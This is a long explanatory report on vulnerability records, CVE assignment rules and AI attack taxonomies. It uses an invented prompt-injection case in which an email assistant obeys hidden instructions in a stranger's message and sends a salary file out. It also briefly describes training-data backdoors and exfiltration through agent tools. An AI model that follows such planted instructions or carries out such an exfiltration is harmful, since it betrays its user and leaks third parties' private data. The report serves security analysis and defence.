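# Shared vulnerability taxonomies and incident records as a way to check AI security claims

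## What a shared record is and what it could be used to check

AI developers often make security claims, such as that an assistant resists a known attack, that a reported flaw no longer exists, or that they understand what went wrong in an incident. Most people who hear these claims cannot inspect the system to check them. A shared record may help. It is an entry in a common list that describes one flaw or event in a format many organisations use, and gives it a name anyone can cite. Ordinary software has had such records since 1999. AI has them only in part, and how much they help an outsider check a claim depends on what they contain.

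In an invented case, a company sells an email assistant, an AI model that can read a user's inbox, search the user's files and send messages. A stranger emails the user, and a paragraph halfway down the message tells the assistant to find the file of staff salaries and send it to an outside address. The assistant reads the message while summarising the morning's mail and sends the file as instructed. The user complains, and three weeks later the developer posts a notice that reads "this is fixed".

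Security specialists call this kind of attack prompt injection. The attacker puts instructions in text that a model reads to make the system act against the wishes of its operator or user.

### The basic terms

A flaw is any condition or behaviour of an AI system that breaks a safety or security policy, written or unwritten. The email assistant's flaw is that it follows instructions from strangers. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can exploit, so this flaw is also a vulnerability. A weakness is a more general type of defect that appears in many products. Here it is roughly the failure to separate instructions from the material the model is supposed to read. An incident is an event that has caused harm, loss or a breach of policy. In this example, the incident happened on the morning the file was sent, though the vulnerability may have existed for months.

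A taxonomy is an agreed set of categories for sorting flaws, attacks or harms. An artifact is a preserved piece of evidence that someone else can examine, such as a hostile message or the log of how the AI assistant responded to it.

Security and safety specialists do not always use "hazard" and "vulnerability" the same way. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for a common system of AI flaw reports, gives both words the same core definition: a set of conditions that may lead to an incident. Safety engineers commonly use "hazard", while security professionals use "vulnerability" for threats to software.

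"Incident" is a more ambiguous term. Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, adopt the security definition, in which an incident is an occurrence that actually or potentially jeopardises a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. This covers occurrences that harm nobody, including attacks that testers carry out in an exercise. Policy definitions are usually based on harm. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, point out that both the EU AI Act and the OECD, an intergovernmental economic body, tie incidents to harm to people, rights, property or the environment. Their own database falls between these definitions because it also accepts "near harm" events, such as self-driving cars running red lights. If a researcher had attacked the email assistant using a test account full of fake files, Bieringer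 and colleagues would count that as an incident, but a regulator using a harm-based definition probably would not. Two honest counts of incidents at the same company could therefore differ a lot.

The vocabulary is unsettled, and some members of the US Congress want a federal agency to help define its terms. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2026), introduced in June as H.R. 9333, would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to build a voluntary programme for reporting AI flaws. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (2026) lists nine terms for NIST and outside groups to consider defining, from "vulnerabilities" to "adverse events", and calls for classifications that separate AI security incidents from AI safety incidents. The amendment itself defines "flaw", in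 the same words as Longpre and colleagues, and adds that a flaw requires neither malicious intent nor harm. None of the AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

### How ordinary software does it

In 1999 security tools had no common names for the bugs they looked for. A company with a network scanner from one vendor and an intrusion alarm from another had to work out by hand whether both had found the same bug, according to the CVE Program's *25th Anniversary Report* (2024). That January David Mann and Steven Christey of MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, proposed a common list, which became Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, or CVE. The CVE Program's *History* dates the list's public launch to September, with 321 entries. Each entry had an identifier,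 a short description and a pointer to more information. The Heartbleed bug, for example, is CVE-2014-0160, so people who use that number can be sure they mean the same bug. By 2024 more than 400 organisations, called CVE Numbering Authorities or CNAs, could assign identifiers. Many of them are suppliers numbering the vulnerabilities in their own products, so the record on a product often comes from the company that sells it.

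A CVE identifier names one vulnerability in particular products. Common Weakness Enumeration, or CWE, names the type of weakness, so the same mistake by different developers can be recorded under the same name. MITRE created this catalogue in 2006 as an outgrowth of CVE, and it now lists nearly 1,000 weaknesses. MITRE's *New to CWE* uses the example of CWE-798, "Use of Hard-coded Credentials", which covers any product whose maker wrote a password directly into the source code. An entry explains the mistake, how it tends to get into a product, what usually follows if an attacker exploits it and what would reduce the danger. It also points to real cases, often CVE records.

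The Common Vulnerability Scoring System, or CVSS, rates how severe a vulnerability is. An analyst answers a fixed set of questions, and a formula turns the answers into a number from 0 to 10. NIST's *Vulnerability Metrics* states that CVSS "is not a measure of risk". If the email assistant had a published severity score, the score would be the same for a bakery and a hospital, though the hospital has far more to lose from a leaked file.

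Most users act on the advisory, a notice that typically lists the affected versions and the update to install or the feature to turn off in the meantime. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) require every supplier that assigns CVE identifiers to publish information about its vulnerabilities where the public can read it without logging in. That information must cite the identifiers and must not contradict the CVE record. A system administrator can then go from an alarm to a CVE identifier, look up the vulnerability's type and score, and find the update.

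None of these four pieces was designed to prove that a fix works. Under the CVE rules, CNAs number vulnerabilities rather than fixes, and a record need not include a test. This gap matters less than it might in ordinary software, because a customer can often install or inspect the update and try the old attack again.

### Why people wanted the same for AI

Before 2020, anyone who wanted to know how AI systems had failed had to read through lists that individuals kept on Google Docs and GitHub. The computer scientist Sean McGregor started work on a more systematic record in late 2018. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2020) introduced the AI Incident Database. Its two models were aviation's record of accidents and near-accidents, which McGregor credits with much of the industry's improvement in safety, and CVE, which then held 141,076 entries.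 According to McGregor, AI lacked a system for numbering incidents so that people could cite them and build on them.

The database gives each incident a number and gathers the published reports about it. Incident 3, the crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX 8, had 18 reports at the time of the paper. The incidents originally had no titles because descriptions change as people learn more and because the companies and non-profits behind the project would have struggled to agree on the wording. McGregor also did not try to impose one taxonomy, and outside groups can each add their own labels to the same incidents. Paeth and colleagues describe two such schemes, one that sorts incidents by the harm done and another that sorts them by the system's goal, its method and the likely technical cause. The email case would correctly appear in the first as something like a loss of privacy and in the second as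 a model that followed the wrong instructions.

The AI Incident Database differs from CVE in two ways that matter for checking claims. Its records start from events and draw mostly on the press and other public documents, while a CVE record starts from a defect, and the company that can inspect the product often writes it. McGregor's paper describes the database's intended users as product managers, risk officers, engineers and researchers who want to avoid repeating someone else's failure. Regulators and sceptical customers would instead use it to audit a company's statement about its own failure.

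After eight years of this work, McGregor (2026) concludes in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that the network of companies and governments sharing incident data "has not materialized in the way we hoped". McGregor now advises governments to begin with AI security incidents, where they already have practices and institutions to copy, and to label the data as security data so that the two communities stop arguing over terminology. Bieringer and colleagues, however, argue that neither ordinary security reporting nor general AI incident reporting will work for AI security without changes, partly because outsiders rarely see the model or data that an attack went through.

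### Five questions about "this is fixed"

To check the developer's notice, a reader has to find out which flaw it refers to, which version the flaw was in, how serious it was, whether someone else can reproduce it, and whether the record is complete.

Shared naming helps most with the first. If the user's complaint and the developer's notice cite the same identifier, they are at least about the same flaw. A category is too broad for this. "Prompt injection" covers the paragraph in the stranger's message, but it also covers a malicious calendar invitation or attachment, and the developer may have blocked only one of these routes. Even an identifier may not show how much was fixed. Under the CVE rules, when a fix is incomplete, the CNA may treat what remains as a new vulnerability, and may give it a new number or keep the old one, so one closed entry does not show that the whole problem is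 gone.

A shared record can state which versions are affected or fixed if its format has fields for them and someone fills them in. According to NIST's *Vulnerabilities* (2022), part of CVE's primary purpose is to tie vulnerabilities to specific versions of code. The current CVE rules require a record to name at least one affected product but only recommend that it name the fixed versions. Recording versions is harder for AI products. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that to repair a flaw they need to know the model, its version, the channel through which the person reached it (such as a website or another company's product) and the location, but most reporting systems have a standard field for little more than the model's name. The email assistant also runs on the developer's servers, so its users have no installed version to compare with the notice. A shared format can hold the statement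 "fixed in version 4.2", but confirming that version 4.2 is answering the user's mail today requires an artifact, such as a signed deployment record.

A shared record can only partly check how serious a flaw is. A common scale lets people compare this flaw with others and notice when a developer calls everything minor. But someone has to supply the facts behind the score, such as whether the assistant could send any file or only recent ones, and whether the user had to click something first. An outsider who doubts the developer's answers needs logs or a test to check them.

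No one can tell from a taxonomy whether an attack can be reproduced. To check, another person needs the full hostile message, the assistant's settings and permissions, and access to the same version. They also need to try it more than once, since a model may follow the message on one attempt and ignore it on the next. According to Bieringer and colleagues, sharing or reproducing an AI vulnerability may mean disclosing data or a model that the owner keeps secret. They see this as a basic difference from conventional software, where people can usually share and inspect the vulnerable piece of code even when the product is proprietary.

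Completeness is the hardest of the five to check, because the reader has to notice what is missing. Fixed fields help a little, because an empty box marked "number of users affected" is easier to notice than a missing sentence. But they don't reveal incidents that were never recorded. If the assistant sent out files from forty other accounts, only the developer's logs would show it, and the reader would need some reason to believe that those logs were complete. Paeth and colleagues, who work from outside reports, treat some uncertainty about cause, extent of harm and technical detail as unavoidable, and recommend marking it openly in the record.

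### Who needs the answers

A regulator has to decide whether the developer had to report the event, whether its account is adequate, and whether to demand more information or take action. The seriousness of the event and the completeness of the account matter most, since legal duties often depend on them. McGregor notes that the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 require incident reports only for the most serious or safety-critical cases. Whether a leak of salary files must be reported might therefore depend on whether one file leaked or forty.

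A buyer, such as a law firm that switched the assistant off after reading about the leak, has to decide whether to switch it back on, with which permissions, and whether to renew the contract. The firm wants to know whether the leak can be reproduced in the version it will be using. If it had the original message, it could send it to its own test account and see what happened, though a single refusal would be weak evidence that the problem was fixed.

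Members of the public mostly decide whether to trust the product with their own mail. But an employee whose salary was in that file may never have chosen the assistant, and more urgently needs to know whether the file went anywhere else. That employee is unlikely to run a test or read a log, and will depend on someone who can.

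## Which AI vulnerabilities get a public identifier

The flaw in the email assistant might never get a CVE identifier that the developer's notice could cite. The developer often decides first whether to assign one, and that decision could depend on something the user never sees, such as whether the faulty code runs on a laptop or on the developer's servers.

### From a report to a number

Anyone can report a vulnerability and ask for a number. Under the CVE Program's current rules, in force since 25 August 2026, the request goes first to the CNA whose agreed scope best fits the product, which is often the company that makes it. That CNA has a "right of first refusal". The podcast We Speak CVE presented this right as the new fundamental concept in the 2024 rules. A developer that is not a CNA has no such right, and the CVE Program (2024) said it would not seek out such developers to offer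 it to them.

The August rules added a requirement that a CNA offer some way to request a number without accepting terms that interfere with publishing a record. A CNA that offers none loses its right of first refusal. This could matter to a researcher who wants a flaw on the public list, because some companies that pay for bug reports ask the researcher to keep the flaw secret in return.

If a flaw is already public and the company refuses to assign it an identifier, or doesn't answer within 72 hours, the decision moves to a Root, an organisation that oversees a group of CNAs. The Root has to decide whether the flaw is a vulnerability and, if so, direct another CNA to assign the identifier. If the flaw is unpublished and the company accepts that it is a vulnerability but doesn't want to assign an identifier, another CNA can do so. If the company denies that an unpublished flaw is a vulnerability,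 the researcher has to open a dispute.

Under this definition, a weakness in a product must be exploitable and cause "a negative impact to confidentiality, integrity, or availability", meaning that someone can read, change or block something they shouldn't. The leaked salary file qualifies because it affects confidentiality, but an insulting email drafted by an assistant would not qualify on its own.

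One exclusion could still rule out the email case. CNAs should not treat getting past an "inherently imperfect" detection technique as a vulnerability, unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific vulnerability. Suppose the developer had a filter that scanned incoming mail for hidden instructions, and the stranger's wording got past it. The developer could argue that filters miss things and that this failure doesn't need an identifier. The user would do better to report that the assistant can send files outside the company without asking anyone. Both descriptions are accurate, but the second identifies a specific defect that the developer can repair.

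The rules favor assigning an identifier. A CNA that can't decide after a good-faith effort should assign one, so that people can at least discuss the problem. If a supplier declares that its product has a vulnerability, other CNAs should agree. No equivalent rule covers a supplier's denial, but in practice the researcher still ends up in a dispute.

Once the CNA has assigned a number and made it public, it has 72 hours to publish the record. The record must name the affected product, describe the vulnerability in English, give its type or cause (normally as a CWE entry) and link to at least one other public source. Since August, a CNA has been allowed to leave the type out temporarily if it doesn't know it yet.

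The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2026) for January describe an anonymized dispute. A researcher reported a flaw to a supplier that was its own CNA, and the supplier did not consider it a vulnerability. A second CNA agreed with the researcher and brought the case to MITRE, which put the two CNAs in touch by email. The second CNA eventually published the record itself. Board members also clarified that the widely quoted 72-hour limit for assigning a number starts only after someone has determined that a vulnerability exists. On that reading, a dispute over whether a flaw is a vulnerability can last much longer than 72 hours. The board agreed that relying on email threads makes it hard to track a case's status and history.

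If a dispute is never resolved, the record carries a "disputed" tag and an explanation. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025) for October show that some participants wanted a group with several perspectives to make final decisions, while others saw more value in showing both sides and letting users judge. Even a disputed record is useful to someone checking a developer's claim, because it makes the disagreement public under a number that both sides can cite.

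### Flaws on the supplier's own servers

The email assistant is a hosted service, so a fix reaches every user at once and nobody has to install anything. This mostly removes the original purpose of a CVE record, which was to tell administrators what to update. But users may still want to know whether their files leaked before the fix, and buyers may want to know how often this happens.

CNAs may not refuse a number solely because a product is a cloud service or uses AI. The rules provide a tag, "exclusively-hosted-service", for records that list only hosted services. But the rules recommend numbering more often than they require it. A CNA should publish and number a vulnerability if it could cause significant harm or if people outside the company need to act or assess their risk. The supplier of a hosted service can say that nobody outside needs to do anything, so the decision then depends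 on whether the flaw could cause significant harm. In a 2024 explanation, the CVE Program urged CNAs to lean towards numbering sufficiently harmful flaws that might become public, even when customers need not act. But the CNA still decides what "significant harm" means, and for the email assistant the CNA would be the developer.

OpenAI is a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) for its own products, and its November 2025 policy explains which flaws get an identifier (OpenAI, 2025). It generally assigns identifiers to vulnerabilities in software it distributes, such as programs people install, but generally not to "server-side issues". Jailbreaks, hallucinations and other model behaviour are outside the policy and have a separate reporting channel. A vulnerability must also be exploitable and important to get an identifier, and misconfigurations and extra layers of defence do not get one. The policy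 covers flaws reported by people outside OpenAI, not those its own testers find in their normal work.

The salary leak would be hard to classify under this policy. A stranger used the model to take the user's data, which fits the policy's test of compromising the confidentiality of systems or data. Someone sorting reports in a hurry might still file it under model behaviour, though it isn't a jailbreak in the usual sense because the user wasn't trying to get forbidden content out of the model. Even if the leak passed the test, it probably wouldn't get an identifier because the flaw is on the server. The policy would generally favour assigning one if the developer had shipped the same faulty logic in a desktop application.

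The exclusion of misconfigurations could also cause disputes, because OpenAI's policy does not specify whether the term covers only customers' mistakes or also OpenAI's own default settings. Under the CVE rules, CNAs should treat a default setting that enables direct exploitation as a vulnerability. The rules would therefore favour calling it a vulnerability if the assistant could send files to outsiders because the developer had left that permission on by default.

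Microsoft has been more open about flaws in its hosted services. In 2024 it announced that it would assign CVEs to critical vulnerabilities in its cloud services even when customers had nothing to install. In June 2025 it published CVE-2025-32711 for a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that runs on its servers. The flaw, which is very close to the invented email case, could let an attacker extract a company's data by sending a hostile email. Two companies with the same flaw could therefore have quite different public records, and the one with more CVEs might simply publish more.

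The Root can review a supplier's refusal to assign an identifier. If the salary leak became public, a policy of not assigning identifiers to server-side flaws would arguably count as a refusal documented in advance, and the Root would have to decide for itself whether the flaw should get one. This requires someone to know about the flaw, publish it and ask for an identifier, so a user who complains privately and accepts "this is fixed" does not trigger a review.

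### Whether a model can have a vulnerability

The flaw discussed so far belongs to the assistant, a product with a name and an owner. But the assistant is built on a model that may also be used in hundreds of other products, which raises the question of whether the model should get the identifier.

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that an AI model should almost never get a CVE. NVIDIA, which makes AI chips and software, describes a model as a file of numbers that does nothing until other software loads it. On this view, most proposed model CVEs concern that other software, tampering in the supply chain, or statistical behaviour that all models share. A CVE for a model would make sense only if the model had failed at its intended job in a way that broke a security property, and if the problem were specific enough to that model for an identifier to help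 users find and fix it. NVIDIA thinks models almost never meet either condition.

NVIDIA compares AI models to databases. In a blind SQL injection attack, an attacker types database commands into, say, a website's search box, and the website passes them to the database. The database answers as designed, and the attacker extracts its contents one bit at a time. The bug is in the website, which should have cleaned the input. Similarly, NVIDIA treats a model that follows a hostile prompt as working normally and places the fault in the application, which failed to control who could query the model or what came out.

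The argument works well for some attacks. Certain file formats for storing models can hold code that runs when someone opens the file. Switching to a safer format removes the danger and leaves the model unchanged, so it makes sense to assign the identifier to the loading software. The CVE Program's AI Working Group, which the security company Zafran dates to August 2024, reached a broadly similar view. According to the October 2025 board minutes, the group had drafted a playbook on when AI vulnerabilities should get identifiers, covering model-loading bugs and prompt injection. It emphasised that most issues arise in applications of models rather than in the models themselves. The board wanted more precise guidance on distinguishing vulnerabilities from weaknesses and exploits.

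The database comparison is weaker for prompt injection. A website's programmer can reliably keep a visitor's text separate from the commands sent to a database. A language model receives its instructions and the stranger's email as one stream of text, so the application's developer can make the model less likely to confuse the two, but can't rule it out. The developer can limit the damage, for example by making the assistant ask before it sends a file. How well the model itself resists the hostile paragraph depends largely on its training.

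The CVE rules weren't written with language models in mind, but they do cover products that are vulnerable because they use another product's functionality. Each product that uses the functionality insecurely gets its own identifier, unless there is no secure way to use it, in which case the shared problem gets a single identifier. A CNA that isn't sure which case applies should number each product separately. NVIDIA is in effect assuming that a secure way to use a model exists. An opponent would say that nobody has found one yet for an assistant with access to private files and outgoing mail. Since both sides can reasonably claim uncertainty, the rules favour NVIDIA's practice for now.

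That practice makes security claims harder to check. If ten companies built email assistants on the same model and all ten leaked files, there could be ten records, and none of them would have to name the model. A law firm buying an eleventh assistant built on that model would search the CVE list for its own product and find nothing. If the model's developer then announced that a new version resisted the attack, there would be no agreed name for the flaw in the old version. Zafran argues that the lack of CVE-like identifiers for AI-specific problems slows repairs, although it sells vulnerability management and so has a commercial interest in the argument. Bieringer and colleagues add that it is also unresolved who owns an AI vulnerability. For the email assistant, the owner could be the model's developer, the assistant's developer or both.

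NVIDIA makes an exception for deliberately poisoned models, which it says may warrant a CVE, though it thinks checks on where data and files came from would often work better. An attacker who slips chosen examples into the training data can give a model a backdoor, so that it behaves normally until it meets a hidden trigger and then does what the attacker wants. For example, an image classifier might label everything correctly except pictures containing a certain small mark. The problem belongs to one file, other people can reproduce it, and publishing a CVE would warn everyone who had downloaded the file to stop using it. The CVE rules also allow, but don't require, a CNA to assign a number to a product that someone has modified to be malicious, including by adding a backdoor.

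Some lists outside CVE accept flaws in models. The AI Vulnerability Database, or AVID, gives each entry its own identifier. According to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), its public site listed 40 vulnerabilities, all from 2022 and 2023, and ten incident reports, the latest from 2025. AVID concentrates on problems that arise during development and does not currently cover deployment, so the salary leak would not fit well there either. With so few entries, a developer's absence from the list is very weak evidence that its systems are secure.

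### How many AI vulnerabilities have numbers

Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, tried to count the AI vulnerabilities already in the CVE list. The study covered about 128,000 records from 2021 to 2025, too many to read by hand, so it used language models in an "actor-critic" arrangement, in which one model proposes a label and another checks it. The models put each record into one of three groups: records unrelated to AI; "AI supply chain", for conventional bugs in the software that AI products depend on; and "adversarial AI", for attacks that exploit the way AI systems themselves work. The models then matched the adversarial AI records to NIST's categories of such attacks.

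About 1.57% of the records, or roughly 2,000, involved AI, and two thirds of those were conventional supply-chain bugs. Only 0.52% of all the records, or about 670, were adversarial, and most of the effort to disclose such vulnerabilities dated from 2024 onwards. This fits what the rules and company policies suggest, since a bug in a library that loads models gets an identifier with little argument, but a model's tendency to follow a stranger's instructions is often not given one.

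The study can't show how common adversarial flaws are, because it counted records, and a flaw that a developer quietly fixed on its own servers has no record. A low percentage could mean that AI systems have few such flaws or that few of these flaws reach the list. Given the policies above, the second explanation seems at least as likely.

The method is also sensitive to small errors because the adversarial category is so small. If the models had wrongly flagged one in 200 ordinary records as adversarial, they would have added about 630 false cases, nearly as many as the whole category contains. CVE descriptions are also often short and may not mention that AI was involved. Maugeri recommends using more capable models and giving them the full advisories and CWE entries along with the records.

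Black Kite's *The AI Factor* cites a report by the security company Trend Micro that found more than 2,100 AI-related CVEs in 2025, 4.42% of all CVEs that year, and about 1,600 in 2024. The total for those two years is nearly twice Maugeri's figure for the whole period. The two counts almost certainly use different definitions of "AI-related", so a claim that AI vulnerabilities have doubled or tripled needs to include the definition used.

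The CVE list is incomplete even for ordinary software. In August 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which sponsors the CVE Program, told federal agencies that the list is not comprehensive and that they should also address vulnerabilities missing from it (*Policy Pulse*, 2026). A developer with no CVEs may have secure products, but it may also have a narrow policy on what gets a CVE, or nobody may be looking for vulnerabilities in its products.

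### Flaws that AI finds in other software

AI also affects the CVE system by finding bugs in ordinary software. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found several vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers, and combined them into an attack that would give an ordinary user complete control of a machine. CVE records for those bugs would describe flaws in Linux, not the security of Claude itself. News stories about "AI vulnerabilities" often don't distinguish bugs found by AI from flaws in AI systems. For checking an AI developer's claims, AI-found bugs matter mainly because they take up the time of reviewers who also handle flaws in AI systems.

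According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026), organisations reported 18,247 CVEs from January to mid-April 2026, 27.9% more than in the same period of 2025. Jerry Gamblin, an engineer who tracks the list, forecast about 70,000 for the year, up from 48,171 in 2025. According to Cybersecurity Dive (2026), GitHub alone had published more than 7,000 by early August, and CISA's response team was handling 360 to 400 cases at a time.

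The CVE Program held a virtual forum about this on 30 July 2026, for which more than 700 people from 70 countries registered. The forum's notes (CVE Program, 2026) describe teams receiving ten times as many reports as before, including duplicates, false positives and reports that cited files that didn't exist. Many respondents found AI useful for drafting records and reproducing bugs, but this didn't make up for the extra volume. Obviously bad reports were becoming rarer, which in one way made things harder, because wrong reports now often look as professional as correct ones. The organisers treated the polling as a trial run, and the people who sign up for such an event are probably the ones under most pressure, so the figures help describe the problem but don't reliably measure its size.

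People who run the system disagree about how serious the situation is. Gamblin argued in a talk at the forum, "The Vulnpocalypse is Cancelled", that CVE exists to name vulnerabilities, that the list is longer partly because more organisations are looking for them, and that only a small fraction of entries need urgent action. Katie Noble, a CVE board member who leads product security response at Intel, told a conference the following week that she did not think the programme was capable of keeping up. These views are partly compatible, because a longer list needn't mean more danger, but someone still has to check each entry before adding it.

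The programme has responded in part by giving OpenAI and Anthropic temporary CNA status so that they can number vulnerabilities their models find in certain software. This is separate from OpenAI's authority over its own products. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* sets the terms for an initial six months. A company must provide reproducible evidence, check for duplicates and have humans validate each finding. It may not number a flaw in a product whose supplier is already a CNA. If the supplier is not a CNA, the company must tell the supplier that it can choose another CNA, and may then publish after 72 hours if no one else has. The company should also propose a fix where feasible.

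Under the pilot's terms, an AI company that assigns an identifier to a bug in a small open-source project has to provide reproducible evidence. The ordinary rules don't require this when the company assigns an identifier to a flaw in its own assistant. The pilot shows that the programme can ask for such evidence when it is worried about quality.

The pilot also covers only part of what AI companies send out. In October, Anthropic began sending model-written bug reports, without human review, to open-source projects that opt in (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers*). These reports are not CVE records, so sending them doesn't break the pilot's terms, but the projects' maintainers have to do the first human check. Board members had already raised concerns about duplicates and credit and asked a small group to review them, according to the CVE Program's minutes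 for 19 August.

The volume has also led some CNAs to take shortcuts. According to the CVE Program's minutes for 5 August, one had put several vulnerabilities into a single record to save effort. Security tools and people reading notices rely on each number referring to one vulnerability. If CVE-X covers four flaws, a vendor could say "we fixed CVE-X" after fixing only three. The program's next minutes show that in September the board planned to make the relevant recommendations mandatory and to work out penalties for CNAs that ignore them.

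The change buyers are most likely to notice is at NIST, which runs the National Vulnerability Database. The database copies every CVE record, and NIST used to aim to "enrich" them all with details such as a severity score and a list of affected products. NIST (2026) announced in April that it could no longer keep up. Submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025, and the backlog kept growing even though staff enriched nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year. NIST now gives priority to records that meet certain criteria, focusing on vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit and on critical software. It still lists the others but marks them "lowest priority", and it moved every unenriched record from before March 2026 into a "not scheduled" category.

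NIST also stopped routinely giving its own severity score to vulnerabilities that the submitting CNA had already scored. When the CNA is the supplier, the only score on the record may now be the supplier's own. An expert quoted by Security Magazine (2026) regretted the loss of a "neutral third-umpire" and pointed out that a supplier might play down a vulnerability to protect its image. The change applies to all software, but it is badly timed for AI products because people still disagree about what counts as a vulnerability in them and which vulnerabilities are severe.

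In August NIST asked for public comment on modernising the National Vulnerability Database (Poireault, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*). Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek responded in *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI* by proposing four structural changes to the whole CVE ecosystem. CISA published a plan in September to improve the quality of CVE data. Starks (2026) reported in *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* that experts were sceptical because the plan did not address the problem of software identifiers and because CISA had not released the baseline figures needed to measure improvement.

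A law firm that doubts the email developer's own rating can ask NIST for a separate score. NIST reviews such requests, but it has set no deadline for answering them.

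## How AI vulnerabilities are classified and scored

If the developer of the email assistant publishes a record of the leak, the record will probably include a category and a severity score. Both are judgments, although they look like findings. Someone, often an employee of the developer, chooses the category from a list and answers the questions that determine the score, and another person with the same facts could reasonably arrive at a different category or score.

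A catalogue could classify the salary leak by the flaw in the product, the attack that exploited it, the general risk it illustrates, or the harm to the people on the payroll. Each approach has its own taxonomies, and a label from one usually omits most of what the others would record.

### Weaknesses

CWE, the catalogue of weakness types, has an entry that seems to fit the email case closely. CWE-1427, *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, covers products that build prompts from outside data in a way that leaves the model unable to distinguish that data from the developer's directives. It sits under command injection, where text that should be data runs as a command. CWE lists "prompt injection" only as an alternative, "attack-oriented" term, because it describes what an attacker does, and the attack can succeed for more than one reason.

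Under the guidance for CWE-1427, another weakness may fit better when a product builds prompts from third-party sources it should not have trusted, "as may occur with indirect prompt injection". In an indirect injection, the attacker leaves instructions in something the model will read later, such as a stranger's email. The guidance doesn't name the alternative, but one candidate is CWE-1426, defined as a failure to properly check a generative model's output. An analyst would pick CWE-1427 if they think the developer should have kept the stranger's text apart from the user's instructions, or CWE-1426 if they think the developer should have stopped the model's outgoing message. Either code would describe a real defect, but a buyer searching for one would miss a record filed only under the other.

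By early December 2026, 32 CVE records carried CWE-1427. One is Amazon's record for Kiro Web, a hosted programming service (CVE-2026-136267). An attacker could plant content that ran commands in the user's environment when the service's AI agent repeated it to the user. Amazon gave the flaw two codes, CWE-1427 and the one for operating-system command injection, so a count of AI flaws and a count of ordinary injection flaws would both include it. According to the description, the flaw arises with agents running particular models, including DeepSeek v3.2 and GLM-5. But the field for affected products lists only Kiro Web, so a search of that field for either model would miss this record.

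Another of the 32, CVE-2026-124158, concerns IBM i, an operating system for business servers. A user could gain administrator rights through an unsafe call to a code library, and the description doesn't mention a language model. The label is probably a typing error for CWE-427, which is one digit shorter and covers programs that load code from a place an attacker can control. One such error makes up 3% of this small category.

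A new version of the catalogue might help with overlapping codes. CWE's *News & Events* (2026) announced version 5.0 in October, with 956 weaknesses and a way to mark entries that overlap. Entries can also show how two weaknesses differ and at what stage of an AI product's life a weakness arises. This could make the relation between CWE-1426 and CWE-1427 explicit, but the analyst would still have to decide which mistake mattered more.

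### Attacks

NIST's AI 100-2 taxonomy sorts attacks on machine learning by the stage of the system's life cycle they target and by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge. The email attack would count as an indirect prompt injection on a deployed system, aimed at breaching privacy. That classification covers how the hostile text got in and what the attacker wanted, but not the assistant's ability to send files outside the company without anyone's approval.

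MITRE's ATLAS breaks attacks into smaller steps and is based on MITRE's widely used catalogue of techniques against ordinary computer systems. An analyst could code the email case as a prompt injection, then the collection of data through the assistant's tools, then "Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation". MITRE's *Updates* (2025) lists that last technique as added in October 2025. This sequence describes the leak more fully than the other schemes do, and it suggests several places where a defence could have stopped the attack.

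The added detail also gives analysts more categories to choose from. The October update added a "triggered" form of prompt injection, which an analyst might choose over "indirect" because the hostile message took effect only when the assistant summarised the mail. MITRE also renamed "LLM Plugin Compromise" to "AI Agent Tool Invocation", so anyone comparing records from before and after the update has to know that both names refer to the same technique.

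In *A Comprehensive Artificial Intelligence Vulnerability Taxonomy* (2024), Pispa and Halunen objected that one vulnerability can enable several ATLAS attacks, so an analyst has to pick one or enter duplicates. They also thought ATLAS was too finely divided to show at a glance which parts of a system are vulnerable. Both objections matter if a regulator wants to count vulnerabilities, but they matter less for describing a single incident, because several labels can all be correct.

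### Common risks

OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit best known for its "Top 10" lists of security risks. On 4 August 2026 it published the third version of its list for applications built on language models. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* lists the top three as prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency, which means that a system has more power to act than it needs. The salary leak fits all three. The developer's notice could correctly call it "a sensitive information disclosure issue" without telling readers that any stranger with an email account could have caused it.

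The order of the OWASP Top 10 is based mostly on practitioners' opinions. OWASP's team gathered 7,714 incidents, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify, but gave practitioners' votes about 75% of the weight and the incident data 25%, according to Cyber Security News. Prompt injection ranked first despite relatively few recorded incidents, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* points out. It is reasonable to trust the voters over the data, since a leak that nobody notices is never recorded. But a buyer can't learn from the ranking how often prompt injection happens, and a developer who claims to "address the OWASP Top 10" has named ten topics without reporting any test results.

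The OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) expanded the new list's mappings to NIST's work, ATLAS, CWE and a separate OWASP Top 10 for AI agents. Such mappings help people find the closest categories in another scheme, but they don't work well as translations. OWASP publishes a table that connects the agent list to the ten "core risks" in its own scoring system, and states that it doesn't claim a strict one-to-one match. "Agent Goal Hijack", the closest agent category to the email case, maps mainly to the core risk "Agent Goal and Instruction Manipulation", but that core risk connects to four different entries on the agent list. A company that converted its records from one scheme to the other and back could therefore end up with different categories.

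### Harms

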